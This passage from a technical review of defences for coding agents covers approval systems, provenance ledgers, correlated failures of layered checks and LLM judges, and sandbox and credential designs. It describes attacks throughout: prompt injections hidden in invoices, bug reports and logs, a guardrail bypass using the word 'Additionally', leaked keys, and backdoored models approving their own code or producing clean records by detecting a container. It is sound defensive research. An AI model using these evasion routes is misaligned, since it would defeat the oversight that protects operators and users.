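*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that runs each shell command in a container with no network access. Caper records which files the command changes, which secrets it reads and which connections it attempts, and a language model compares this record with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. If not, Caper restores the container to its earlier state and gives the agent a reason. Caper doesn't run the command again after approval, so the command can't change after the model has checked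 it.

The team tested Caper on 102 tasks in which the user asked the agent to run a tool that secretly damaged the project. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins. When the team removed the record of effects, the same approver blocked 61.8% of them, because it treated the command as suspicious but could not tell the two versions apart.

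The approver still matters. With a weaker model in that role, harm occurred in a third of the dangerous tasks even with the record. Caper also can't undo effects outside the container, such as a sent message, so it turns off the network. A program that detects the container, or waits before doing harm, could produce a clean record, and the tests included no attacker who tried this.

### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

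An operator can know exactly what the next action will do and still not know enough to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the auditor. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. It then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the tool, but the request doesn't show what is in the file.

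The team's solution is a ledger that records where each file came from. Whenever the agent creates a file, the ledger gives it the combined ancestry of everything the agent used to make it:

ancestry(new file) ⊇ ancestry(input 1) ∪ … ∪ ancestry(input *k*)

This rule keeps every sensitive source on record in the ledger, though the new file may not contain data from every input. The approval screen shows the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action awaiting approval, and a one-sentence summary of the steps' combined effect. Here, the summary is that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The user can open the recorded steps behind the summary and decide whether the action breaks the restriction.

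Hossain and colleagues tested the ledger on 80 volunteers in four groups of 20, each with a different approval screen. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Original restriction and full log, in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
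| Ledger, with the same facts as the log | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is uncertain whether organising that information as a ledger helped further. After adjusting for differences between the tasks, the team estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, there were seven unsafe approvals out of 30 with each screen.

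These volunteers only had to review requests, and half of those requests were unsafe. Developers busy with their own work would probably be less alert. They might also be unwilling to spend half a minute on each prompt, so a screen like this suits a few important actions better than every command.

The software behind the ledger can also block actions without asking anyone. In tests with two small open models, it cut the number of runs with an unauthorised effect from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 out of 120 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer harmless tasks.

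These results depend on a complete record of what the agent did. The software detected 69 of 80 violations that built up over several steps, but only 51 when the team removed part of the record. A client-side proxy often has an incomplete record because it can't follow what a command does once the command starts.

The three designs address different mismatches, so a proxy could combine them. Wang's token prevents one agent or session from using another's approval, but doesn't make the prompt accurate. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway adds an accurate card and locks every argument. Neither design determines what earlier steps have put into a file, but the ledger does if its record is complete.

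### What an accurate approval leaves open

Weng's guarantee covers whether the description is accurate, but not whether the operator understands it. In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers approved about a quarter of unsafe requests even when the relevant facts were together on one screen. A summary can also be wrong, and people may trust it more than a raw log. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing whether people notice deliberately incorrect summaries, but they haven't yet run that test.

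An operator can also approve an accurately described action because of a false belief. A developer who wrongly believes that company backups now go to a new address will approve an upload to that address, however clearly the card displays it. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway can warn that the agent has never sent anything to a recipient before, which might prompt the developer to check with a colleague, but it cannot determine who owns the address.

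Finally, the display has to be trustworthy. A passkey signs the hash of an action but doesn't show the action to the user. Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that checks security proofs, to prove that their gateway runs only what the user approved. The proof assumes that the approval page shows the action being signed. Without this assumption, Tamarin found the expected attack, in which the page shows one action and gets a signature for another.

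Showing the approval page on a separate phone keeps it away from malware on the agent's machine. Using the phone made no measurable difference in the team's experiments, but none of them attacked the machine's display. Wang's prototype keeps the secret key in a file that the agent's user account can read, so an agent that found the file could in principle issue its own approvals. Malicious code that runs when a project opens could also read the file.

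## The argument for layered defence and how well it holds

Malicious start-up code that can read the key to Wang's approval tokens might also be able to rewrite the proxy's rules. In that case, an operator who had counted the approval check and the proxy as two layers of protection would lose both.

Security engineers usually respond to an imperfect control by adding another, a practice called layered defence or defence in depth. This is the best argument for using a proxy despite its gaps. The strength of the argument depends on which attacks each layer can stop and whether the layers tend to fail together.

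### From armies to Swiss cheese

The idea of layered defence comes from military strategy. OscarD (2025) questions its popularity in a forum post, *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, and gives the example of a country protecting its capital from invasion. The country does better to spread a limited budget over nuclear deterrence, intelligence, armed forces and diplomacy than to put everything into one of them, partly because the thousandth warhead adds much less than the tenth. An outpost that can't stop an army can still delay it and raise the alarm.

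Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper contains two related ideas. The first is separation of privilege, the principle that a lock needing two keys is more robust than a lock needing one. The second is a warning that a secure system has to prevent all unauthorised use, so its designers have to show that they have anticipated every possible threat. They therefore recommend an "expansive view" of the problem, and warn that concentrating on protection mechanisms, especially unbeatable ones, can create false confidence in the whole system. Separation of privilege can strengthen one mechanism, but designers need the expansive view to find attacks that bypass it.

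The best-known model of layered defence is the Swiss cheese model of James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents. *Patient safety in dentistry* dates it to 1990. Each barrier against an accident is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and harm occurs only when the holes in all the slices line up. In the version described in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, the holes open and close at random. That assumption suits hospitals, where nobody is trying to get a hazard through to the patient, better than computer security.

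### Two claims under one name

People use "defence in depth" for two different claims. The first is that several controls on the same attack path make the attack less likely to succeed. For example, a prompt injection meant to steal a file may have to get past the model's own training, the proxy and a network filter.

The second claim is that different paths need different controls. OscarD gives the example of pandemics, which can start with a virus that jumps from animals to people or with one built in a laboratory. Monitoring animals addresses only the first path, and screening orders for synthetic DNA addresses only the second.

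Johnston's *Layered Security* (2010) draws on his work testing security at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Many government sites have both a perimeter fence and tamper-evident seals on valuable items. The fence keeps outsiders out, while the seals are mostly there to detect theft by insiders, who enter through the gate with a badge. Managers may mistakenly think of the two as backups for each other.

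Signing a model file lets an operator detect a replaced model, which a proxy can't do, but it doesn't stop prompt injection. It makes sense to have both, though the operator still has only one control against each of these attacks.

The second claim is better supported than the first. The first depends on how often the controls miss the same attacks, which has to be measured. The second requires only that a control doesn't act on a path at all, and a proxy plainly doesn't act on the commands a harness runs at launch.

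### Multiplying miss rates on one path

Suppose an attack has to get past *n* controls, and control *i* misses a share *mᵢ* of attacks. If the controls miss attacks independently, the share that gets past all of them is:

*m₁* × *m₂* × … × *mₙ*

Two controls are independent if one missing an attack doesn't change the chance that the other misses it. If each missed 10% of attacks, together they would miss only 1%.

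*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) extends this to ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten layers fail together one time in 10 billion. If the layers always fail at the same time, they fail together 10% of the time, and nine of the ten add no protection.

Real controls fall somewhere in between, often because one event can disable several of them, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Johnston's example is a guard who takes a bribe to switch off a building's electricity, which disables every electronic lock, camera and alarm. For a coding agent, the common cause could be control of the operator's account, a shared settings file, or one language model that both runs the agent and judges its calls.

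Reliability engineers often measure this with the beta factor, the chance that whatever made one control fail also makes the others fail. If each control misses 10% of attacks and the beta factor is 0.2, shared causes alone let through 2% of attacks. Adding more controls with the same weakness can't reduce that figure.

### Adding up the paths

An operator also needs to know the chance that an attack succeeds on any path. If attacks on different paths are independent, that chance is:

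P = 1 − ∏*ₖ*(1 − *aₖ* ∏*ᵢ* *mₖᵢ*)

Here *aₖ* is the chance that somebody attempts an attack on path *k* in a given period, such as a year. The inner product, ∏*ᵢ* *mₖᵢ*, is the share of attempts that every control on that path misses, and it equals 1 if the path has no controls. The outer product is the chance that all paths stay safe, so subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of at least one successful attack.

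The following numbers are invented to show how the formula behaves. Each column after the second gives the chance that an attack succeeds with a different set of controls.

| Path | Chance of an attempt | No controls | Proxy missing 10% | Proxy missing 1% | Proxy missing 10%, start-up control missing 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls in a session | 20% | 20% | 2% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Code that runs at start-up | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 1% |
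| The model's weights | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Deceiving the operator | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| **At least one success** | | **28.5%** | **12.4%** | **10.8%** | **8.8%** |

The first proxy is clearly worth having, since it cuts the total risk by more than half. But making it ten times as accurate lowers the risk by only another 1.6 percentage points, and even a perfect proxy would leave a risk of 10.7%. Adding a fairly mediocre control at start-up lowers the risk by 3.7 points, because that path was previously unprotected.

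This result depends on the attempt rates, which few operators will know. It assumes that in-session attempts are four times as common as start-up attempts. If they were about nine times as common, the better proxy would save as much as the start-up control. The ratio could well be that high for an agent that reads strangers' web pages all day but opens only its operator's own projects, and its operator should improve the proxy first.

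The formula also counts all successful attacks as equally bad. A corrupted model could cause harm in every project for months, so the 1% in the table may deserve more attention than its size suggests. If a start-up attack also disables the proxy, the damage is worse but the total stays the same, because the formula has already counted one success.

An operator might add a second in-session control instead. If it also missed 10% of attacks, independently of the first, the total would fall to 10.8%, the same as with the better proxy. If it missed half of the attacks the first control missed, the total would be 11.5%. The benefit of the second control therefore depends on how many of the first control's misses it catches.

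### Why separate checks miss the same things

Two teams can build checks without ever speaking to each other, and the checks may still fail together. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained why in 1985, in a model of programs written separately to do the same job. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the model to AI systems that write and check code. For two checks on an agent's actions, it gives:

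joint miss rate = *m₁* × *m₂* + Cov(*d₁*, *d₂*)

Here *d₁* and *d₂* are the chances that the first and second checks, respectively, miss a particular action. Their covariance is positive when actions that are harder for one check to catch also tend to be harder for the other.

Suppose 90% of harmful actions are easy to recognise, and each of two checks misses 5% of these. The other 10% are hard, perhaps because the command is disguised, and each check misses 55% of them. Each check then misses 10% of harmful actions overall. Both checks miss 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55², or 3.25%, which is more than three times the 1% given by multiplying their overall miss rates. The checks in this invented example share no code or designers, but both are more likely to miss the same actions.

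John Knight and Nancy Leveson found the same thing experimentally in 1986. They tested 27 programs written independently to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Ghanem attributes this to people with similar training making similar mistakes in the same hard places. He cites two studies from 2026 that repeated the experiment with coding agents and also found substantial shared failure.

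Language models may be less independent of one another than people with similar training, because models from competing companies learn from much of the same public text. Ghanem therefore argues that independence has to be measured for each pair of checks and can't be assumed because they come from different companies.

The covariance can also be negative if the cases that are hard for one check are easy for the other. Ghanem cites work by Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showing that deliberately different methods can, in principle, perform better together than independent ones.

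### Security products that fail together

Security companies have sold layered defence for decades, and in 2013 the testing firm NSS Labs measured how well it worked. *Correlation Of Detection Failures* (Frei, 2013) reports results for 37 products from 24 vendors, including firewalls, intrusion prevention devices and antivirus programs. The firm attacked them with up to 1,711 exploits (programs or data that take advantage of a software flaw).

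Only 19 of 606 pairs of products blocked every exploit in their tests. Multiplying the two products' miss rates underestimated the joint miss rate for 554 of the pairs, by a factor of 6.1 on average. A few extreme pairs raise that average, and the largest underestimate was by a factor of 87. In the 2013 firewall test, eight exploits got past all nine devices, although a model of independent failures predicted that none would get past more than three.

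Still, the second layer helped a lot. A single network device missed 5.8% of exploits on average, and a pair missed 0.8%. If the devices' failures had been independent, a pair would have missed about 0.3%. Adding a second antivirus product helped less, reducing the miss rate from 45.4% to 26%.

Frei blames the shared failures on vendors buying threat information from the same sources, which leaves their products open to the same exploits. His results don't show how much an operator gains from combining very different kinds of product, because the antivirus test used only 43 exploits, and too few of them were also used in the network tests to allow a comparison. All the exploits were publicly known, and new ones might be even more likely to get past every product.

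### Rules and language models as a pair

Yang asked the same question about checks on agents' actions, using 560 actions that a guard ought to block. One check was AgentTrust's current set of 174 rules, and the others were language models acting as judges. Two Claude models each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. If their errors were independent, both models would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. The rules missed 13.4%. If their errors were independent of those of one of these Claude models, the rules and the model would both have missed 1.4%, close to the actual 1.3%.

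To compare different combinations, Yang calculates how many independent layers would produce the same joint miss rate:

*n* = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*)

Here *g* is the geometric mean of the checks' individual miss rates, which for two checks is the square root of *m₁* × *m₂*. If two checks miss independently, the joint rate is *g*² and *n* is 2. For the two Claude models, *n* is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3, so the second judge added about a third of a layer.

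Complete overlap gives 1 only when both checks have the same miss rate. Otherwise the lowest possible value, which Yang calls the floor, is above 1, and a result is meaningful only when compared with its floor. The table uses Yang's stricter count, where referring an action to a person doesn't count as stopping it.

| Combination | Harmful actions that all missed, out of 560 | Equivalent layers | Floor |
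|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet | 53 | 1.22 | 1.15 |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 35 | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet | 32 | 1.44 | 1.17 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rules and Claude Haiku | 14 | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| Rules and Claude Opus | 7 | 2.09 | 1.06 |

Four language models together missed more harmful actions than the rules combined with a single model. Using judges from different companies made little difference. When Yang added a DeepSeek model, pairing it with each of the other four judges gave 1.26 to 1.34 layers, about the same as pairing two Anthropic models.

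A check's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to other checks. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they added nothing to any group of three judges, because the judges were already catching the same actions. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 85.7% of harmful actions on its own, caught two or three that each group of judges had missed. A team choosing a second check should therefore test the two together and count the harmful actions both miss.

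Although the rules are independent, they missed 52.9% of actions involving cloud accounts and similar services, which they weren't written to cover, so a judge combined with them would still let through about half of what the judge missed alone. All three collections of actions also came from AgentTrust's own project, whose developers had added rules after some of the test cases exposed gaps.

On a collection of risky scripts from another team, every check missed most of the scripts, and the rules were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. The pairs of rules and judges also did not pass the formal test of independence that Yang had set in advance. Yang detected no overlap in the main collections, but that doesn't show there is none.

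### What a person adds to a classifier

In an Anthropic study, a paid tester and auto mode's classifier judged each of 1,053 dangerous commands. The published counts allow a similar calculation of how often both missed the same command.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

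If a command could run only when both the classifier and the human tester allowed it, 110 dangerous commands would get through, compared with 116 for the classifier alone. This would lower the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%.

Part of the reason is that the commands that fooled the classifier were also harder for people to catch. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. The bigger problem is that testers refused few commands of any kind. Even if their misses had been independent of the classifier's, the joint miss rate would have been 9.5%.

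Yang's formula gives 1.92 layers for this pair, only slightly above the minimum possible value of 1.88. When one of the checks misses 86% of attacks, the result is close to 2 however much the misses overlap.

The arrangement of the checks matters even more, because a second check adds protection only if either check can stop the action on its own. Many harnesses let a person overrule an automatic block. If the testers had made the final decision on every command the classifier blocked, and had decided as they did in the study, the two checks together would have stopped only 137 of the 1,053 commands (13%), compared with 89% for the classifier alone. People might look harder at a command that a classifier has just flagged, but the study didn't test this.

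This also bears on whether to count referrals to a person as catches, a choice that reversed five of Yang's conclusions. One judge, GPT-5.5, referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a person. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those counted as caught and 9.8% if they counted as missed. Yang had no data on the people who would receive such referrals. If they were anything like Anthropic's testers, the true miss rate would be much closer to 9.8%.

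### Safety techniques inside the model

An operator may count the model's own safety training as another layer, or as several, since providers combine techniques. Dung and Mai compared seven such techniques to examine whether they would fail under the same conditions. These included training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, debates between AI systems in front of a human judge, and methods that alter a model's internal representations.

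Dung and Mai then considered seven ways these techniques might fail. One is that a technique makes the model less capable or more expensive, so developers skip it. Another is that a model's abilities jump past the level at which the technique works. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these failure modes, though with considerable variation.

This analysis is theoretical, so it can't give a beta factor for any real model. But the sleeper agents that Hubinger and colleagues trained are a concrete case of shared failure. Dung and Mai point out that training on human ratings, fine-tuning on harmless examples and training against deliberate attacks together did not remove the backdoor. These methods all correct behaviour that appears during training, and the backdoor stayed hidden until its trigger appeared.

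Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique that fails under different conditions to a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as the rest. Yang's results with rules and judges suggest the same. An operator does better to treat a well-trained model as one layer than as several.

### Attackers who look for the holes

All the calculations so far treat attacks as random. A capable attacker can study each layer and design an attack that gets through all of them. OscarD argues that for attackers above a certain level of skill, each additional weak layer adds very little difficulty, so one very strong layer may be better than many weak ones. In a reply, Chris Leong compares weak layers to six children standing in line in front of a tank.

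None of the attacks in Yang's tests adapted to the checks, and Yang warns that a score near two layers offers no assurance against an attacker who aims for the actions both checks miss. Yang also describes an earlier study in which the attacker adapted to a system with seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Failures were positively correlated in all 15 pairs of defences the researchers could measure. But all seven defences depended on the same model, so the study doesn't show how a rule set and a judge would hold up against an adaptive attacker.

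An attacker may also be able to practise against a proxy in private. Anyone can run mcpwall, for example, on their own computer because it is open source, and adjust a command until it passes. Practising against a classifier on a provider's servers is harder, because the provider can record the attempts.

Attackers can also change paths. In the invented example, suppose the proxy's success leads half the in-session attackers to try start-up code instead. Attempts in a session fall to 10% and attempts at start-up rise to 15%. The total risk with the first proxy is then 20.9% instead of 12.4%, so much of the proxy's apparent benefit disappears. Adding the same start-up control as before reduces the risk to 9.7%.

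Stacking checks on one attack path is less useful against adaptive attackers, who can study the whole stack. Layered defence can also cover paths that would otherwise be open, which becomes more valuable as attackers move towards them.

Layers that an attacker can eventually beat may still be useful, because they take time to study and a failed attempt can alert the defenders, as with OscarD's outposts. The alerts help only if somebody reads them. If a proxy blocks 50 attempts and nobody notices, the operator has no chance to respond before the next one gets through.

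### The cost of another layer

Adding layers can reduce missed attacks, but it also increases false alarms, because any one layer can interrupt a harmless action. If two independent checks each flag 2% of harmless calls, together they flag almost 4%. In a task with 300 harmless calls, that means about 12 interruptions, compared with six for one check. AgentTrust's false alarms rose in this way when its developer added a language-model judge to the rules.

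When those alarms go to a person, one layer can weaken another. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that refers five actions a day to its reviewer with one that refers 500. The second guard's routine questions use up the attention that the reviewer needs for the dangerous action, even though most people would call that guard safer. The paper therefore treats human attention as a limited resource to use where it matters most.

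The layers also have to be simple enough for people to check. Saltzer and Schroeder advise designers to keep protection mechanisms as small and simple as possible, because an error that allows unintended access won't show up in normal use, so someone has to find it by inspection. Every extra layer adds code to inspect, settings that can conflict with those of other layers, and usually a program with access to sensitive data. Johnston adds that easily exploited weaknesses often lie where two layers meet, and that spreading a budget over many layers can leave all of them too weak to work.

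These drawbacks are more a reason to choose layers carefully than to use only one. A short, human-readable set of rules runs in milliseconds. In Yang's tests, adding such rules to a group of judges helped more than adding another judge usually did. Blocking a few dangerous actions outright takes none of the reviewer's attention.

OscarD presents layered defence as a choice between one strong layer and several weaker ones, since money spent on one layer isn't available for another. A commenter called zeshen objects that safety engineers don't see it as a trade-off. They add a second barrier because even a very good one sometimes fails, and they don't make the first one weaker as a result. Zeshen's description is probably more accurate for most operators, because many of the controls they lack, such as updating an old harness, cost very little.

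### When layers become an excuse

Johnston mainly criticises the people who manage layered security. At least two dozen times, including at nuclear facilities, he saw somebody show a security manager a simple, successful attack and a cheap way to prevent it. The manager declined the fix because there were other layers. Johnston accepts that declining may sometimes be right, but the managers did so without checking whether any other layer would stop that attack.

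Operators of coding agents can easily make the same mistake. A team might learn that its version of an agent runs a project's code before the trust prompt, but put off the update because it has a proxy. The proxy can't help there. The team could have found this out by asking which of its controls acts on that attack, and when.

The attitude can spread from managers to everyone else. Johnston describes guards and employees who notice something suspicious but assume that another layer will deal with it. An operator does the same when they approve a strange command because they assume the proxy would have blocked anything dangerous. If the proxy passed the command to the operator because it couldn't classify it as safe or dangerous, then neither of them has checked that the command is safe.

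Johnston recommends layered security where a careful study of the threats supports it. He also recommends it for new applications that nobody understands well yet, because several layers can give people time to learn how each one performs. Coding agents fit that description. But he says people must maintain and improve each layer as seriously as they would if it were the only one.

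## Controls that cover what the proxy misses

A team with an outdated coding agent can limit the damage from most attacks by restricting what any program on the machine can read, change or contact, even if it can't predict which attack will reach it first. These restrictions work without anyone recognising the attack, so they apply to a start-up hook, a hijacked agent and a corrupted model alike.

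*Containing the Autonomous Operator*, the design for agents that manage server clusters, assumes that an attacker already chooses every tool the agent calls and every argument it passes, so each control has to work even then.

### A sandbox that exists before the project opens

A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits what a program can reach. On Linux, it can give a program a view of the disk that contains only permitted folders. Apache Magpie is a project that helps open-source maintainers use coding agents. Its guide, *Secure agent setup*, gives the example of a command that looks for cloud login keys and gets the error "No such file or directory", because the folder that holds them isn't part of its view.

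Sandboxes vary in strength. A container shares the kernel of the machine it runs on, so a single kernel flaw can be enough for an attacker to escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so the attacker has another barrier to break.

The sandbox also has to contain the right programs. According to Apache Magpie, Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, but the agent's own tools for reading and editing files work outside it, with the user's full access. Start-up hooks don't go through the shell tool either, so this sandbox may not contain them. Pirch and colleagues found that personal agents also differ in what they sandbox. IronClaw isolates tools it calls directly but not those it reaches through MCP, while NemoClaw runs the whole agent in a sandbox.

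For an unfamiliar project, the safest order is to create a disposable virtual machine, copy the project into it and launch the harness there. Start-up code still runs, but it finds little besides the project. Deleting the machine also removes any hooks or false memories that the code planted. This protection fails if the operator shares their home folder with the virtual machine, or copies the infected project back to a laptop and opens it in an agent.

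### Credentials and network access

An agent can leak any secret it can access. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes three agents that leaked their own access keys after reading instructions in strangers' proposals, bug reports and comments. One of them, GitHub's Copilot agent, hid the keys from the shell commands it ran, but a command could still read them from the program that launched it.

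A safer design gives the key to a separate program that makes requests on the agent's behalf, so the agent never receives the key and can't reveal it. The agent can still ask that program to do something harmful, so the key should permit only what the task needs and expire soon afterwards. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, tools also check the permissions of the person who made the request, so an employee can't use the agent to do something they couldn't do themselves.

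*RFC-AI-0002* (Potiuk, 2026) describes a simpler measure, part of Apache Magpie's setup, for a developer's own computer. Developers often keep keys in environment variables, which the agent inherits. A wrapper script removes nearly all of these variables before it starts the agent, and the developer can add back one key for one session. Because the wrapper runs before the harness launches, start-up code doesn't inherit the removed keys either.

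Network limits can stop data from leaving after malicious code has read it. A program outside the sandbox receives each outgoing connection and forwards only those to permitted sites. Apache Magpie lists several gaps in its own version. Some permitted sites, such as GitHub, accept uploads, so an attacker could collect data there. The filter also relies on the site name a program gives when it connects, so a program can sometimes give a permitted name and reach a different site on the same large content network. An agent that uses a hosted model also has to send its context to the model's provider.

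To steal private data through an agent, an attacker usually needs the agent to have access to the data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send messages out. The Frontier Model Forum discusses a proposal to forbid agents from having all three at once. An operator could, for example, let an agent read strangers' emails but send messages only to approved recipients. That would prevent most theft, but an injected instruction could still make the agent delete the inbox.

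### Staged changes, outside logs and recovery

An operator can allow an agent to read and to propose changes, but not to make them. A separate program with write access then applies each proposal after automatic checks or human review. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, an agent that wants to alter a running service can open a pull request against the service's configuration. Once a person merges it, other software makes the change and keeps the old version. According to the paper, a subtly harmful proposal can still pass every technical control, so only the reviewer can catch it.

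Logs should be kept where the agent can't alter them. A firewall's record of connections survives even if malicious code erases everything inside the sandbox. A sudden run of refused calls in the logs is a strong sign that an attack is in progress, though logging alone doesn't stop it. Of the four personal agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, three had no system logging and the fourth, NemoClaw, had only some.

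When a team discovers an attack, it has to stop the agent before repairing the damage. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends a single, rehearsed procedure that revokes the agent's credentials, shuts it down, cuts off its network access and ends its sessions. The team can then restore code from version control, data from backups and the agent's memory from an earlier snapshot.

The agent's credentials must not give access to the backups, or an attacker could delete both the original data and the backups. A recent backup may also contain the planted hook or false memory, so the team needs the logs to work out when the attack began. No backup can retrieve data that has already leaked.

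### How GitHub combines these controls

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs coding agents on GitHub Actions, the company's service for automated jobs such as testing. A team describes a task in plain English, such as sorting new bug reports, and the agent carries it out unattended. Rojas (2026) dates the full release to 28 October 2026 in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*.

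By default, all the programs in an Actions job can reach the same secrets and connect to any site. GitHub's *Under the hood* and GitHub's *Security Architecture* explain how Agentic Workflows separates them:

1. A compiler turns the team's description into a fixed job. In its strict mode, it rejects direct write permissions and network rules that use wildcards.
2. The agent runs in a container with read-only access to GitHub and no secrets.
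3. Three trusted programs run in containers of their own. One is a firewall, one holds the key to the model, and one holds the keys to the agent's tools.
4. The agent's proposed changes go into a buffer.
5. After the agent exits, filters check the type and number of changes, such as a limit of three pull requests, and remove secrets and unwanted links. A second AI agent looks for leaks and malicious code.
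6. Separate jobs with write permission apply whatever passes.

The program that holds the tool keys also filters tool calls, much as a client-side proxy does, but the agent's container prevents malicious code from accessing that program directly.

### Three attacks on a GitHub workflow

**Start-up code.** If a stranger's pull request contains a start-up hook and a maintainer runs a workflow that opens the pull request in a coding agent, the hook runs before the first tool call. The container limits the damage first, because it contains no keys. The firewall then blocks connections to sites that aren't on its allowlist, and the hook can't write to the repository.

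The hook can still read any code the agent can read and put its own proposals in the buffer. GitHub warns that the program holding the model key is not a barrier against code already inside the agent's container, so the hook could probably use the model at the team's expense. GitHub's diagram also shows the job saving its cache, a store of files for later runs, before the AI check begins. The hook might therefore be able to leave files there for the next run.

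**Corrupted weights.** A backdoored model might try to upload the team's login keys when its trigger appears. The keys aren't in the container, and the firewall blocks unlisted destinations. But these controls don't stop the model from writing a subtle security flaw into a pull request, because writing pull requests is a normal use of the system. By default, the AI check uses the same engine as the agent, so a backdoored model could approve its own work.

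A team can add an independent scanner, such as Semgrep, which searches code for known kinds of flaw. If the scanner misses a flaw, a human reviewer is the next control that might catch it. Any flaw the reviewer merges could stay in the product for years.

An attacker can also deceive the operator. For example, someone posing as a colleague can persuade an administrator to let a bug-sorting workflow read all of the company's repositories. The later controls treat this permission as legitimate. GitHub's documentation states that its checks on proposed changes don't protect against permissions that people assign wrongly.

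The security firm Noma exploited such broad access in a test, although nobody had deceived an administrator. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes a workflow that could read private repositories and comment on public bug reports. Noma's researchers filed a public report with a hidden instruction, and the agent copied a file from a private repository into a public comment. GitHub's guardrails should have prevented this, but the researchers bypassed them by adding the word "Additionally".

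The limit on types of change was the first control to have any effect, since it let the agent comment but not alter code. The agent could still leak the file in a comment, and deleting the comment wouldn't help if someone had already copied it. A key limited to a single repository would have prevented the leak, but the deceived administrator had given up that restriction.

By default, GitHub now hides outsiders' content from agents in public repositories. Its documentation describes this filter as acting on tool calls, so the filter may not cover the text of the report that starts a workflow. Teams can also weaken the design by granting direct write permissions or adding custom jobs. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the protections don't cover either.

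### A server cluster and a developer's laptop

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* applies the same ideas to Kubernetes, software that runs programs across groups of servers. In one example, an attacker writes a log entry telling any agent that reads it to shut down an online shop's checkout to free up capacity.

One agent reads the logs but can't change anything. It passes a summary to a second agent, which plans the repairs and never reads the raw logs. If the second agent still asks to reduce the checkout service to zero copies, a gateway rejects the request. If the gateway is misconfigured, the cluster's control software rejects the same request, even from an agent with a stolen key.

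The design is careful, but the paper reports no measurements of how well it works. The two refusals also depend on rules that people must write and keep consistent, and a team that forgets a dangerous action in one set of rules could easily forget it in the other.

Apache Magpie's setup is for a developer's own computer, where the agent works alongside personal files. Besides using the wrapper script and the sandbox, it bars the agent's file tools from reading folders that contain keys and asks for approval before actions that other people will see, such as publishing code. It also blocks common download commands, but Apache Magpie calls these blocks advisory because an attacker can write the same command in another way, so it relies on the network list instead.

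Potiuk adds an optional check that software can't fake. The developer keeps the code-signing key on a hardware device and has to touch the device before it signs. A hijacked agent can prepare a change but can't sign it alone. To avoid constant touching, the recommended setting lets the device keep signing for 15 seconds after each touch, and an attacker could use that time to sign a change.

| Design | Where the agent runs | What its makers exclude or leave open |
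|---|---|---|
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | GitHub Actions | Permissions set too broadly; leaks through indirect signals, such as timing |
| *Containing the Autonomous Operator* | A server cluster | Poisoned weights; security of the model's server; unwise actions that the rules permit; data sent to the model's provider |
| Apache Magpie | A developer's computer | Secrets inside the project; data sent through permitted sites; malicious MCP servers in the user's own settings |

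Documentation can also be wrong about what a design covers. Potiuk's proposal, last updated in September 2026, says that the setup doesn't filter network traffic on Macs, while Apache Magpie's guide says that it does. Testing the setup gives better evidence than either document. Potiuk recommends running a few commands that should fail, such as one that reads a cloud key, and repeating them after every Claude Code upgrade.

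### Which control helps against which attack

How much a control helps depends on what the attacker wants, so each row below gives one specific goal. The ratings are judgements, not measurements, and assume the operator has set up each control properly.

| Attack | Proxy | Sandbox created first | Separate, task-only credentials | Named network destinations | Staged changes | Outside logs | Backups |
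|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-session injection: delete a live database | Limits | No effect | Prevents | No effect | Limits | Detects | Limits |
| Start-up code: steal login keys | No effect | Prevents | Prevents | Limits | No effect | Detects | No effect |
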